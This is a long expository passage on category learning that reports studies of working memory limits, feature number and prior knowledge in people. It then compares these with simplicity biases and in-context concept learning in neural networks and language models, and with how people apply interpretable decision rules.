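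The prediction reverses if people can choose which dimensions to consider. If they consider only head shape, every pair inside a group matches and every pair across groups differs, so the pair inside a group is more similar in all 500 comparisons. Pothos and his colleagues have used this idea to predict when people will sort by one dimension and when by two. When items vary continuously, two clusters can overlap on each dimension separately but be well separated when both are considered, so the simpler description uses both dimensions.

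Such a model depends on the structure of the items, so it can't explain why people's preferences change when the structure stays the same. The cartoon animals, the introverts and extroverts, and the boats all had the same ten-item structure, but the share of groupings based on overall similarity ranged from zero to well over half. To predict a person's grouping, we would also need to know the theme, the procedure and how much time the person had.

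### Why a preference is weaker evidence than a failure

Those shifts are also the main reason to be cautious about using free classification to judge how hard a category is. Someone who sorts the animals by head shape may still be able to use the family resemblance grouping. Most people learn family resemblance categories when they get feedback, as the results on Type IV showed. A person in a sorting task may never have considered the experimenter's category, whereas a learner who fails after hundreds of corrected trials has tried to find it.

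A grouping also provides little data. In the usual version of the task each person produces only one, and people can reach the same grouping in different ways, as happened with the eight family resemblance groupings of the 12 animals. Researchers can learn much more about what a learner is doing from an error curve over several hundred trials.

Still, the preference for sorting by a single property is relevant to interpreting neural networks. A researcher who looks at the inputs that activate a network feature and tries to say what they have in common usually has no one to correct a wrong guess. People in that position will probably notice a single shared property first, if they can find one, and settle on it even if the feature responds to a looser combination of properties. They might still learn the combination if someone taught it to them.

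Some experiments without feedback still have a right answer. In 1999 Gregory Ashby, Sarah Queller and Patricia Berretty told people that the items came from two categories but never told them whether their answers were correct. People found the categories when a single dimension separated them. When the boundary was diagonal, they still sorted by one dimension. This is stronger evidence of a bias toward single dimensions than a preference in free sorting, because the participants were trying to find the experimenter's categories. But people can learn diagonal boundaries with feedback, so the experiment shows only that they fail to discover them without it.

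People can fail to notice even categories that depend on one dimension. Ell and Ashby (2011), in *The impact of category separation on unsupervised categorization*, kept two clusters of items as far apart as in earlier studies but let the items within each cluster vary on the dimension that separated the clusters. People did badly, and many never worked out which dimension mattered. Ell and Ashby say that current models of learning without feedback generally can't account for this. A category defined by a short rule can therefore still be hard to find from unlabelled examples, because people also need its members to be tightly grouped on the dimension the rule uses.

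## Working memory, number of features and the effect of prior knowledge

Most of the categories described so far vary on two to four dimensions, few enough for a person to consider them all. Medical images and paragraphs of text vary on many more. How many a person can handle depends partly on *working memory*, which holds a small amount of information for use during thinking. A learner testing the rule "white and square, or black and triangle" has to keep the rule in mind, compare it with the current card and remember which rules have already failed.

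### Seven items, four items and four variables

The best-known estimate comes from Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. In some of the experiments he reviewed, people heard single tones and identified each one from a known set. They managed about 2.5 bits of information per judgment, roughly equivalent to telling six tones apart without mistakes, and enlarging the set did not increase this amount. In other experiments, people repeated back lists of digits, letters or words, usually managing about seven items. Miller suspected that the similarity between the two figures was a coincidence, and *Category-based grouping in working memory and multiple object tracking* notes that he used the number mainly as a rhetorical device.

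Miller measured the length of a list in *chunks*, units the person already knows. Someone who has learned to turn each group of three binary digits into a single digit (101 becomes 5, 000 becomes 0) can remember the 18 digits 101000100111001110 as 504716. One man who had practised such codes could repeat 40 zeros and ones without a mistake.

*The Magical Mystery Four* gives a lower figure, three to five meaningful items for young adults. People can recall more by silently repeating a list, so to prevent this, Zhijian Chen and Nelson Cowan (2009) had participants say "the" repeatedly while they studied the words. Recall fell to about three units, whether a unit was a single word or a pair of words that the person had learned to associate, so people who knew the pairs remembered about twice as many words.

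Remembering four things is different from working out how they affect one another, so Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, measured capacity by the number of variables a person can relate at the same time. Graeme Halford and three other colleagues tested the limit in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), using graphs of statistical interactions. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other. If buyers prefer white cards to black ones only when the cards show squares, colour and shape interact. If that pattern holds for large cards but not for small ones, the interaction is three-way, and a correct description must include all three variables.

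Participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. They also became less confident as the interactions grew, according to the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked. The participants were academics used to interpreting this kind of data, according to the blog post *You can handle four variables at a time* (2005), so unfamiliarity with graphs is unlikely to explain the drop in performance.

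Type VI, the hardest of the six card categories, is a three-way interaction, because the effect of changing a card's colour depends on both its shape and its size. Under Halford's limit, a similar odd-even category with five features should be impossible to grasp in a single step. But someone who knows the rule can easily sort the cards by counting the relevant values one at a time and checking whether the total is odd. People can therefore avoid the limit when they can handle the variables one after another instead of considering them together.

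### Capacity and speed of learning

In 2011 Stephan Lewandowsky tested people's working memory and then taught them all six types. *Why Does Higher Working Memory Capacity Help You Learn?* (Lloyd, Sanborn and colleagues, 2017) reports that people in his study with higher capacity tended to make fewer errors on every type. A single underlying ability could account for the differences between people on all six types, and it correlated highly with their performance on the four memory tests, which covered words and spatial positions.

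This was a problem for COVIS, the theory that people learn rule-based categories with working memory and information-integration categories largely without it. But eight cards are few enough to memorise, and memorising them might draw on working memory whatever the type of category. Lewandowsky and three colleagues therefore ran a stricter test the following year, in *Working Memory Does Not Dissociate Between Different Perceptual Categorization Tasks*, using striped patches that varied continuously. The 109 participants, all Taiwanese students, each took three memory tests and learned three rule-based and three information-integration categories, with 396 trials per category.

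The researchers used a statistical method that estimates an ability from several imperfect tests of it. When they assumed that working memory was unrelated to information-integration learning, as COVIS predicts, the model fitted significantly worse. When they assumed it was equally related to both kinds of learning, the model fitted as well as when they let the two relationships differ. The correlation between working memory and learning was 0.52, so differences in capacity were associated with about a quarter of the variation in learning. A second experiment also contradicted COVIS.

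The figure of 0.52 applies to the estimated abilities. Correlations between a single memory test and performance on a single category ranged from 0.07 to 0.31, so one test score is a poor guide to how fast a person will learn a particular category. It is also less certain that the two relationships are equally strong than that they exist, because 109 people are too few to detect a modest difference between them.

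Lloyd and colleagues suggest why capacity might help. In their model, a learner keeps a small set of guesses about the category in mind. After each item, guesses that predicted the label badly tend to drop out, copies of better ones replace them, and the learner tries small changes to each. Someone with only one guess can easily get stuck on a poor one. Learning speeds up as the number of guesses grows, but the improvement is small beyond about 20. The model makes Type I the easiest and Type VI the hardest, though it doesn't give Type II an advantage over Types III to V. (Lewandowsky's participants barely showed one either.)

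The evidence is less clear on whether working memory capacity also affects how people learn. *Whichever way you choose to categorize, working memory helps you learn* (2012) found that capacity predicted how fast people learned but not which strategy they chose. In *Individual differences in learning and transfer*, capacity was associated with whether people relied on rules or on remembered examples.

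### When less capacity seemed better

In *Individual differences in category learning*, DeCaro, Thomas and Beilock (2008) taught 71 students two rule-based and two information-integration categories. Students with more working memory learned the rule-based categories in fewer trials but needed more trials for the information-integration ones. The correlations were modest (about 0.24 and 0.27). The researchers attributed the slower learning to high-capacity students testing elaborate rules for longer, which delays the procedural learning that information-integration categories require.

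The information-integration task was unusual. Its items had four binary features, and an item belonged to category A if it had at least two of three particular values. This is the Type IV category with an added irrelevant feature, so a person who looks at just one relevant feature is right 75% of the time.

DeCaro, Thomas, and Beilock (2008) counted a category as learned after eight correct answers in a row. In *A note on DeCaro, Thomas, and Beilock (2008)*, Tharp and Pickering (2009) pointed out that people could reach this criterion with a simple rule, and that many who did so made a mistake in the next eight trials. A short calculation supports them. If someone is right 75% of the time and the mistakes fall at random, a run of eight correct answers takes 36 trials on average, and a run of 16 takes about 395 trials.

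DeCaro, Carlson and colleagues (2009), in *When and how less is more*, repeated the experiment with 30 students from the top and bottom quarters of the capacity range and applied both criteria. The table shows the average number of trials the students needed, out of a maximum of 208.

| Category and criterion | Low capacity | High capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, 8 correct in a row | 24 | 16 |
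| Rule-based, 16 correct in a row | 35 | 27 |
| Information-integration, 8 correct in a row | 73 | 97 |
| Information-integration, 16 correct in a row | 201 | 168 |

Under the stricter criterion, low-capacity students did worse than the others instead of better. They used one-feature rules about half the time, compared with 36% for the others, and the students who relied most on such rules were the fastest to get eight correct answers in a row. DeCaro and her colleagues accepted that the early success of low-capacity students did not come from procedural learning. *More is generally better* (2017) reports two experiments with 160 people, in which those with more working memory also tended to be more accurate when they had to combine dimensions.

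On present evidence, more working memory capacity helps people learn both kinds of category. The episode also shows that when a test is lenient, people using a partial rule can appear to have mastered the category. Any study of whether people have learned a complicated concept runs this risk.

### Do more features make a category harder?

Three binary features allow eight possible items, and 16 allow 65,536. Those 65,536 items can be sorted into two groups in 2 to the power of 65,536 ways, so a learner who had to consider every grouping would never finish. Statisticians call this growth in possibilities the *curse of dimensionality*. Yet young children learn to recognise dogs, which have far more than 16 features.

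In *Do Additional Features Help or Hurt Category Learning?*, Vong, Hendrickson and colleagues suspected that the effect of adding features depends on whether they are informative. They asked 886 people to sort drawings of amoebas with 4, 10 or 16 legs, where each leg came in two forms. In every condition, one leg predicted the category correctly 90% of the time. The other legs were useless (50%) for some people, weak clues (70%) for others, and just as good (90%) for a third group, which makes a family resemblance category. Everyone had 100 trials with feedback.

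| How well the other legs predict the category | Change in accuracy from 4 to 10 legs | Change from 4 to 16 legs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −11 points | −15 points |
| 70% | −8 points | −11 points |
| 90% | −1 point | +2 points |

Extra legs hurt performance when only one leg was a good clue to the category, but made no reliable difference when all the legs were equally good clues. In the first case, most of the drop came between 4 and 10 legs, and the further drop between 10 and 16 was too small to be reliable.

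The number of legs also made no difference in a second experiment, with 888 people, where every leg was equally informative, at 90%, 80% or 70%. This was true even at 70%, where people averaged only 63% correct in the last block, which suggests that extra legs had no effect in the first experiment for some reason other than the family resemblance category being too easy.

That score is low, since people could have got 70% by using any single leg. They gained nothing from the additional legs, although someone who knew how informative the legs were and used them all could have scored about 78% with four legs and 95% with 16.

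Vong and colleagues explain both results with a learner who attends to one leg at a time. When only one of 16 legs is useful, the learner may spend many trials on the wrong ones. The learner can use any of them when all are useful, so extra legs don't slow the search or improve accuracy. A model of this kind fitted most individuals better than one that used every leg, although in the hardest conditions many people's scores looked like guessing.

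In 2006, Aaron Hoffman and Gregory Murphy found that people learned family resemblance categories that varied on eight dimensions as quickly as ones that varied on four. People who learned the eight-dimension categories also knew more of the individual features by the end. In their third experiment, the extra features even improved learning. Vong and colleagues did not find such an improvement and attribute it to other differences between the categories being compared.

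The two studies mostly agree on accuracy, but otherwise they measured different things. Vong and colleagues recorded only whether people named the category correctly, so their amoeba experiment doesn't show how many features participants had learned. Someone who knows one feature and someone who knows six can both score 80%, but the second person will cope better when some features are hidden. The amoebas' features were also independent of one another within each category, unlike those of most real animals.

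### Knowledge that connects the features

Features that make sense together are easier to remember. Someone learning about a vehicle with treads, thick insulation and a heated cabin can guess that it is built for the Arctic. They can then remember "Arctic vehicle" instead of three separate facts, which can help them recover a feature they have forgotten.

In 2008, Hoffman, Harris and Murphy varied both the number of features in a category and whether prior knowledge connected them. Prior knowledge increased the number of features people learned, and the benefit was larger for categories with more features. A further experiment indicated that people had learned the features during training, rather than learning only the theme and working out the features when tested.

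Knowledge can reverse the usual order of difficulty. In a 1991 study, Michael Pazzani showed people pictures of an adult or a child doing something with a balloon. When the category had the meaningless name "alpha", people learned an "and" rule (the balloon is small and yellow) more easily than an "or" rule (the person is an adult, or is stretching the balloon). When people had to predict whether the balloon would inflate, the "or" rule was easier. It fitted their prior beliefs that adults can blow harder than children and that a stretched balloon inflates more easily. No measure based only on the logical form of the rules could predict this reversal.

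Experts build up this kind of knowledge over years. William Chase and Herbert Simon showed in 1973 that after seeing a position from a real game for five seconds, a chess master could put back about 16 pieces and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master lost the advantage. The advantage came from knowing familiar groups of pieces, each of which counted as one chunk, rather than from a better memory in general.

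Chunking variables together makes the relations between them harder to see, as Halford and his colleagues illustrate with speed. Distance, time and speed are three related variables, but a driver reading a speedometer treats speed as a single variable. To work out what happens to the speed if the journey takes twice as long, the driver has to go back to all three. An expert who sees a combination as a single thing may therefore struggle to explain what it consists of.

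### Learning to see new features

Prior knowledge and chunking both work on features that people can already perceive. In 1998 Philippe Schyns, Robert Goldstone and Jean-Pierre Thibaut argued that people also create new features when the ones they have don't separate the categories they need to learn. On this view, a person's basic features depend partly on the categories they have learned.

Schyns and Luc Rodet had tested the idea a year earlier with drawings of "Martian cells". One category of cells contained shape *x*, another contained shape *y*, and a third contained the two shapes joined. People who learned the joined category last tended to treat it as "*x* and *y*", and accepted cells in which the two shapes were separate. People who learned it first tended to see the joined blob as a single shape, and did not accept those cells. Both groups saw the same categories, so the order of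 learning affected which features they used.

A learner who saw "matching" as a basic feature of the cards would have a shorter rule for Type II. Nobody has shown that practice could make people see coloured shapes that way, and it may be much easier to fuse two blobs that touch than two properties as distinct as colour and size. People can sometimes learn a new feature quickly from instructions, as the novices did when they were told which small bump to look for on a chick.

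### One judgment and years of practice

Practice can improve memory for one kind of material without improving it for another. In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported on a student who could at first repeat about seven digits. After more than 230 hours of practice he could repeat 79. He was a keen runner and had learned to treat groups of digits as race times. When the researchers switched to letters, he could remember only about six.

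Practice had made his chunks larger but had not increased the number he could hold. In a single judgment, a person can hold three to five chunks or relate about four interacting variables, and there is little sign that training removes these limits. To judge more variables than that, people have to work in steps, write things down or learn to recognise combinations as one thing.

Years of training therefore help with a particular category only if it offers such combinations. A learner can memorise all 32 cases of a category with five binary features, even if they follow no pattern. With 16 features there are 65,536 cases, too many to memorise, so the learner needs a stepwise rule, a familiar theme or a new feature that summarises several old ones. The amoeba experiment lasted 12 minutes and the striped-patch study about four and a half hours. Both were too short to show where a dedicated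 learner would stop improving, or whether people with less working memory would eventually catch up.

The number of features in a category's description is therefore a poor predictor of how hard the category is to learn. A better predictor would be the number of pieces a particular learner has to hold in mind together, which may be three for a radiologist and twelve for a novice looking at the same scan.

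## Neural networks and language models given the same learning tasks

Researchers can give neural networks the same category-learning tasks as people. If a network makes most of its errors on the categories that people find hardest, people are more likely to be able to learn the groupings it forms in training. If it quickly learns categories that people cannot, we should expect more of its concepts to be too hard for people to learn. Errors on these tasks are only indirect evidence about the concepts a network forms outside them.

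### Networks and straight boundaries

Back-propagation, the standard way to train a network, compares the network's output with the correct answer, works out how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly to reduce it. In 1993 John Kruschke, who had designed ALCOVE, fitted ordinary back-propagation networks to human learning data and found that the networks did not attend selectively to dimensions as people do, lost old associations when they learned new ones, and could be too sensitive to linear boundaries between categories.

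The six card types help to explain the third fault. Each hidden unit in such a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through an S-shaped curve. If the weights start small, every unit works on the nearly straight middle of its curve, so the network at first computes little more than a single weighted sum of its inputs. In Type IV, three of the four members are white, three are square and three are large, so each feature has a correlation of 0.5 with membership. The features vary independently across the eight cards, so we can add the squares of these correlations, and the best weighted sum explains 75% of the variance in membership. It explains 100% for Type I, 50% for Type III, 25% for Type V, and none for Types II and VI. A learner that relied on this sum would find Type II as hard as Type VI, but people sorting coloured shapes do not.

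### Measuring a bias towards simple functions

Modern networks have many layers and can represent almost any division of their inputs. They often have far more connections than training examples, so they could fit the examples in a vast number of ways, most of which would give useless answers on new cases. In practice they usually end up with a sensible one. A popular explanation is that networks are biased towards simple functions. (A function here is a complete assignment of outputs to inputs.)

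Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured this bias on functions of seven binary features. Seven features give 128 possible inputs, so each function is a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2 to the power of 128 such strings, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers set the connections of a ten-layer network at random, recorded the string it produced, and repeated this 100 million times. How often a function turned up gave its probability before any training. They scored complexity with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which works like a file-compression program and gives low scores to strings made of repeated pieces. The probability of a function *f* fell exponentially with its complexity *K*:

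P(*f*) ≲ 2^(−*aK* + *b*)

where *a* and *b* are constants. The number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, so a learner that chose among them at random would almost always get a complex one. In an ordinary network, the two trends roughly cancel, and low and high levels of complexity come up about equally often.

The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any training set of this size perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance on the test. Ordinary networks did well when the target function was simple.

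The bias towards simple functions isn't equally strong in every network. Mingard and colleagues weakened it in networks with tanh units by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. The altered networks made many more errors than ordinary ones on simple targets, and typically settled on functions more complex than the target. On very complex targets, both did badly. In networks with ReLU units, another common kind, the range of the starting weights made almost no difference. The bias helps only because the patterns we want networks to learn tend to be simple, and it gives no advantage when averaged over all possible targets.

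A compression score also differs from the rule lengths that psychologists use. Suppose we list the 128 inputs in counting order and write 1 for each input with an odd number of features present and 0 for the rest. In the resulting string, the first 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 digits are followed by the same digits with zeros and ones swapped. The string is very regular, but a formula for it made from "and", "or" and "not" needs at least 49 literals. So we can't assume that the functions networks favour are the ones people would find short.

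Networks and people seem to start learning in the same way. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a task whose labels formed a hierarchy. Early on, the networks gave every input the same output, which matched the average frequency of each label. For a category containing two of our eight cards, that output would be 0.25 for every card. The researchers proved that simple linear networks must pass through this phase if they include a bias term, an adjustable constant added regardless of the input. They also saw the phase in image-recognition networks. People who practised the task over three days showed the same early pattern in how often they correctly rejected labels that did not apply. But at this stage the learner has not yet used any feature of the items, so the similarity doesn't indicate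 which categories will be hard to learn.

### A network trained on everyday categories

The networks described so far start with no experience, while human volunteers have already learned thousands of categories. In *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024) tried to give a network a substitute for that experience. They used Claude-v2, a language model (a network trained to predict text) that Anthropic released in 2023, to write realistic category tasks. With one prompt, they had it name features and two categories, such as sodium, fat and protein content for healthy and unhealthy foods. With a second, they had it list items with numerical values and labels. They collected around 10,000 tasks, each with three, four or six features.

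The researchers compared the tasks with 28 real-world data sets. On both collections, a simple linear classifier levelled off at about 75% accuracy. Most tasks in both had a roughly linear boundary, with many exceptions.

They then trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, by *meta-learning*, which means training a network to learn. In each task the network receives items one after another and predicts each label from the labelled items that came before. Training adjusts its connections to make

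Σₜ log P(*yₜ* | *x*₁, …, *xₜ*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁)

as large as possible on average, where *xₜ* is the item at step *t* and *yₜ* its correct label. After 500,000 rounds the researchers froze the connections. From then on, the network could learn a new category only from the examples in the sequence in front of it. They call the result ERMI, short for ecologically rational meta-learned inference.

On the six card types, ERMI did better on Type I than on Type VI, and Types II to V clustered together, as they do for people. Jagadish and colleagues (2025) go further and describe ERMI's order of difficulty as the same as people's. The mean squared difference between its error rates and people's was 0.03, compared with 0.26 for a network of the same design trained only on artificial tasks with linear boundaries. For that network, Type II was as hard as Type VI and Type IV was easier than Type III,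 as the calculation for a weighted sum predicts. The two networks differed only in their training tasks, so the tasks must explain ERMI's more human-like result, although the experiment does not show which property of them matters.

The fit is less impressive than it looks from these figures. For each network, the researchers added whatever amount of randomness to its answers brought its errors closest to people's. ERMI also stopped improving after four blocks, whereas people kept improving on most types until the end of the experiment. Jagadish and colleagues then compared models on individual choices from a replication that used Types I to IV. ERMI fit best for an estimated 43% of participants and John Anderson's rational model of categorisation (1991) for 41%, a difference well within the margin of error.

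ERMI matched people fairly well on two other tests. After training on the nine cards of the 5-4 structure, it classified six of seven new cards the same way as most people and was at chance on the seventh. With practice on a set of 14 items with six features each, it came to behave more like an exemplar model, as people do. But the exemplar model fitted ERMI better from the second block, whereas people took more than five blocks to reach that point.

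The researchers also gave the card problems directly to Claude-v2. After three blocks it made no errors on most types, but it made more errors on Type II than on Types III, IV and V. The mean squared difference from people's error rates was 0.18 for Claude-v2 and 0.05 for ERMI. In 2025, Jagadish and colleagues again found that language models used directly explained people's choices less well than ERMI did. The tasks Claude-v2 wrote resembled real ones closely enough to train ERMI to learn much as people do, although Claude-v2 didn't learn that way itself.

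### A network trained on short rules

Marinescu and colleagues chose the bias themselves by training their network on concepts from the Rational Rules grammar. They used a method that looks for good starting connections, θ, by minimising

Σ *L*_test(θ − α∇*L*_train(θ))

over the training concepts. The bracket contains the connections after one corrective step of size α on a concept's labelled examples, and *L*_test is the error that remains on its test items. Good starting connections are therefore ones that need only a little correction to fit a new concept. The researchers also flipped some labels at random, with probability *e*^(−*b*)/(1 + *e*^(−*b*)), which is 27% when *b* is 1 and just under 5% when *b* is 3.

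On the 5-4 structure, the trained network explained 95% of the variance in people's answers. The same network without this training gave every card a 52% chance of belonging to category A and explained none of the variance. The trained network also learned the non-separable structure from the 1981 experiment on linear separability more easily than the separable one, as people did in the larger replication.

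The network matched people poorly in one test, where an item belonged to the category if its third and fourth features had the same value. This is the either-or rule of Type II with two extra features. At *b* = 7, the network agreed closely with people on the eight training items, classifying them with 96% to 98% confidence in the right answer, but it put all eight new items on the opposite side from most people. For example, people assigned 0000 to category A 66% of the time and the network 14% of the time. People mostly followed the matching rule, while the network seems to have relied on the first two features, each of which is right for six of the eight training items. Marinescu and colleagues suggest that rules that mention features so many times were rare in the training concepts, so the network had little practice with anything similar.

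### Language models and examples in a prompt

A user can also teach a language model a category by listing labelled examples in the prompt and asking about a new case. This is called *in-context learning*. Like ERMI after training, the model learns from the examples in its input without changing its connections.

Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, tested whether longer rules are harder for language models to learn from examples in a prompt. They invented a word, "bnik", whose meaning might be "fewer than 5" or "between 5 and 10". Each model was given 20 examples of whether Alice has bnik of some number of apples, half of them positive. They measured a concept's complexity by the number of operators in its shortest description, which is one for "fewer than 5" and three for "between 5 and 10". As complexity rose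 from one to five, average accuracy fell from 83% to 66% for Gemma 2 9B and from 90% to 74% for the larger Qwen2 72B. The correlation between complexity and average accuracy was between −0.85 and −0.96 for the four models tested, but each correlation was calculated from only five averages, and the one for the largest model just missed statistical significance.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have a simplicity bias similar to people's, but they did not test any people. The concepts are also about numbers, and rules with more operators usually have more boundaries to locate. With twenty examples, a learner can locate one boundary more precisely than several, so almost any sensible learner would lose accuracy as the rules got longer.

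*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) uses rules and human data from an experiment by Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman, in which people worked out what makes an object "wudsy". People saw up to five coloured shapes at a time, chose the ones they thought were wudsy, and were then shown the correct answers. The language models received the same objects as text, such as "medium blue rectangle". Of the 112 rules, 34 combined features with words like "and", "or" and "or else", and 78 depended on the other objects in the set, such as "the only blue object".

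The table gives accuracy on the last quarter of the objects, when learners had seen most of the evidence. The Bayesian model searches through logical rules much as Rational Rules does.

| Learner | Rules that combine features | Rules about the set |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 74% |
| Gemma 7B | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-4, when also asked to state its rule | 93% | 69% |
| Bayesian model | 99% | 88% |

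GPT-4 labelled the objects well but often stated the wrong rule. After seeing all the evidence, it stated a rule equivalent to the true one for 44% of the rules that combine features, compared with 82% for the Bayesian model. It stated none of the 78 rules about the set correctly. Its labels agreed with its own stated rule about 96% of the time, so the stated rules were a good guide to how it classified objects. An approximate rule is often enough for high accuracy. When the true rule was "if it is a circle, it is blue", GPT-4 answered "rectangle or triangle", which leaves out the blue circles but fits 93% of the labels.

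GPT-4 struggled most clearly with the three rules built on "or else", the operation that makes the rules for Type II and Type VI short. The rules it stated for them fitted only 53% to 74% of the labels it had seen. The Bayesian model, which has "if and only if" as a basic operation, had no trouble with them. We don't know whether people state such rules better than GPT-4, because the original experimenters found people's descriptions too vague to analyse. Loo and colleagues conclude from their four experiments that language models fit people's behaviour at least as well as Bayesian models do. They also report that an earlier study with the same stimuli found GPT-4 well below human accuracy, and suspect that the prompts or changes to the model explain the difference.

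### When two rules fit the same examples

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) tested which rule GPT-4 follows when the examples in a prompt fit both a simple rule and a complicated one. The examples were strings of five to seven binary digits, labelled either by copying the first digit or by taking the majority of three other digits. For our cards, these are Type I and Type IV rules. When every example fitted both rules, GPT-4 usually labelled a new string according to the first digit. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers agreed more with that rule. The test covered one pair of rules with 50 prompts, so it shows only that the tendency exists.

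To see where such a tendency might come from, the researchers trained small transformers on sequences of symbols. In some sequences, each symbol depended only on the one before it (order 1), and in others on the previous three (order 3). An order-3 description can reproduce any order-1 sequence exactly, yet the trained networks used order-1 statistics for order-1 sequences. Probability theory recommends the same choice. The log probability of a sequence *X* under order *s* is approximately

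log P(*X* | *s*) ≈ (fit to the sequence) − [*V*^*s*(*V* − 1)/2] log *T*

where *V* is the number of symbols and *T* is the length of the sequence. The second term is a penalty for flexibility. With three symbols and a sequence of 300, it comes to about 17 for order 1 and 154 for order 3. If both orders fit equally well, the simpler one wins by a huge margin.

Transformers trained only on order-3 sequences, however, used order-3 statistics even for order-1 sequences. The tendency to follow the simpler explanation therefore depends on what a network has trained on.

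Claude-v2, GPT-4, Gemma 2 and Qwen2 date from 2023 or 2024, and newer models are much more capable, so these error rates probably don't describe current models. Claude-v2 was already close to perfect on most of the card problems after three blocks. If a model makes no errors, its error rates can't show which problems are harder for it, so there is no order of difficulty to compare with people's. Testing a current model would require harder categories, or a count of how many examples it needs before it stops making errors.

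### Learned from a prompt or stored by training

A model that follows simple rules when learning from a prompt may still have complicated concepts stored in its connections. The category in a prompt affects the model only while the prompt is there, whereas its stored concepts come from training on huge amounts of text. The experiments above test learning from a prompt, so they don't show which inputs activate the features that the model already has.

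The simplicity bias in training doesn't settle this either, because Mingard and colleagues measured the complexity of a network's outputs. Suppose one hidden unit is active for cards that are white or square but not both, and another is active for squares. An output unit that is active when exactly one of those two is active will pick out the white cards. The network's outputs then follow Type I, the easiest of the six types, even though one of its hidden units has a Type II structure.

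One study of stored categories looked directly at what models had absorbed from their training text. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, examined 199 pairs of a category and a typical feature, such as airplanes and "fast", in two families of language models whose training text is public. These were Pythia, at ten sizes, and OLMo 3, at two. The researchers measured how strongly a model expected the feature as the next word:

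*G* = log P(feature) − log P(most likely word)

A score of 0 means the feature is the model's top choice. A model that uses the category sensibly should score about the same after "red airplanes are" as after "airplanes are", higher when the text mentions strong engines, and lower when it mentions broken engines.

Larger models were better at ignoring irrelevant details like colour. The smallest Pythia model passed this test for 71% of pairs, and two of the largest passed it for about 96%. But larger models were worse at using helpful details. The smallest gave the feature a higher score in a strengthening context for 82% of pairs, while the largest were near 50%, no better than chance. The researchers suspect that bigger models memorise the bare statement so firmly that extra context adds nothing.

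In these models, frequent word-for-word repetition of statements such as "airplanes are fast" was correlated with less flexible use of the category. To test whether repetition was the cause, Mun and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on children's stories with invented facts inserted, such as that "pezzdens" are fast. Repeating the statement word for word made the model less flexible, while a mixture of statements, examples, exceptions and explained exceptions made it more flexible. The model's grasp of the category therefore depended on how the text presented the same fact, which a difficulty score calculated from the category's structure doesn't take into account.

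## Tests of how well people use rules and concepts taken from models

Once somebody has worked out a model's rule, other people can read it and follow it, which is much easier than discovering it from examples. Type VI is the hardest of the six card types to learn from examples, but people who know its odd-even rule can sort the cards by counting.

When people are given a rule to follow, categories also differ less in difficulty. If the rule is written as a *decision tree*, a person checks one feature at a time until the category is settled. Type VI requires three checks for every card. Type IV, the family resemblance category, requires two checks for half the cards and three for the other half, an average of 2.5. The shortest formula for Type VI has ten literals and the shortest for Type IV has five, but a person using the trees makes only half a check more per card, on average, for Type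 VI. A score for learning difficulty therefore may not predict how hard a rule is to use.

### Longer rules and newly named concepts

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how several kinds of complexity in a rule affect people using it. They used *decision sets*, which are lists of independent if–then rules. For example, one rule might recommend dairy or vegetables for an alien if the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy. The rules recommended food in one version of the experiment and medicine in the other, and the researchers chose aliens so that nobody would have relevant knowledge. They wrote the rules by hand to resemble those that learning programs produce.

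The rules stayed on the screen while people worked out the recommendation for a given alien, checked a recommendation, or said whether changing one fact about the alien would make a recommendation right or wrong. The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 150 for each of six experiments, but kept only 367, mostly because the rest failed practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already handle logical rules reasonably well.

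The table multiplies the estimated effect of each added line, term, concept or repetition by the range tested. Times come only from correct answers.

| What changed | Range | Extra time, medicine | Extra time, food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines in the decision set | 2 to 10 | 9 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Terms in each line's recommendation | 2 to 5 | 7 seconds | 5 seconds |
| New intermediate concepts | 1 to 5 | 24 seconds | 24 seconds |
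| Appearances of each relevant condition | 2 to 5 | 6 seconds | 3 seconds |

The effect of new concepts was reliable in both versions, and the effect of repeated conditions in neither. The number of lines and terms had a significant effect in only one version. (The paper's text says this was the food version, but the probabilities it reports point to the medicine version.)

None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Each extra term in a recommendation lowered the odds of a correct answer by 11% to 13% in both versions, but this was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy ahead of speed, and they suspect that people dealt with the extra complexity by taking longer.

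The type of question affected accuracy much more. In the medicine version of the experiments on size, the odds of answering a "what if" question correctly were about a quarter of the odds of working out a recommendation correctly. In the food version, they were under a fifth. So someone who can apply a rule may still find it hard to reason about what would change its answer.

The new intermediate concepts were either written out each time or given a name. For example, if several rules about our cards mention "a white square or a black triangle", each rule can repeat that condition, or such cards can be defined as "matching" and the rules can use that name. People took 13 seconds longer with names in the medicine version and 8 seconds longer in the food version, although Lage and colleagues had expected names to help. An earlier round of experiments, *How do Humans Understand Explanations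 from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), had found similar differences of 12 and 15 seconds.

The extra reading doesn't explain the delay. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a longer report by Lage and colleagues, shows that each named concept added one line to a four-line decision set. This added three lines on average, and in the experiments on size, an extra line slowed people by only about a second.

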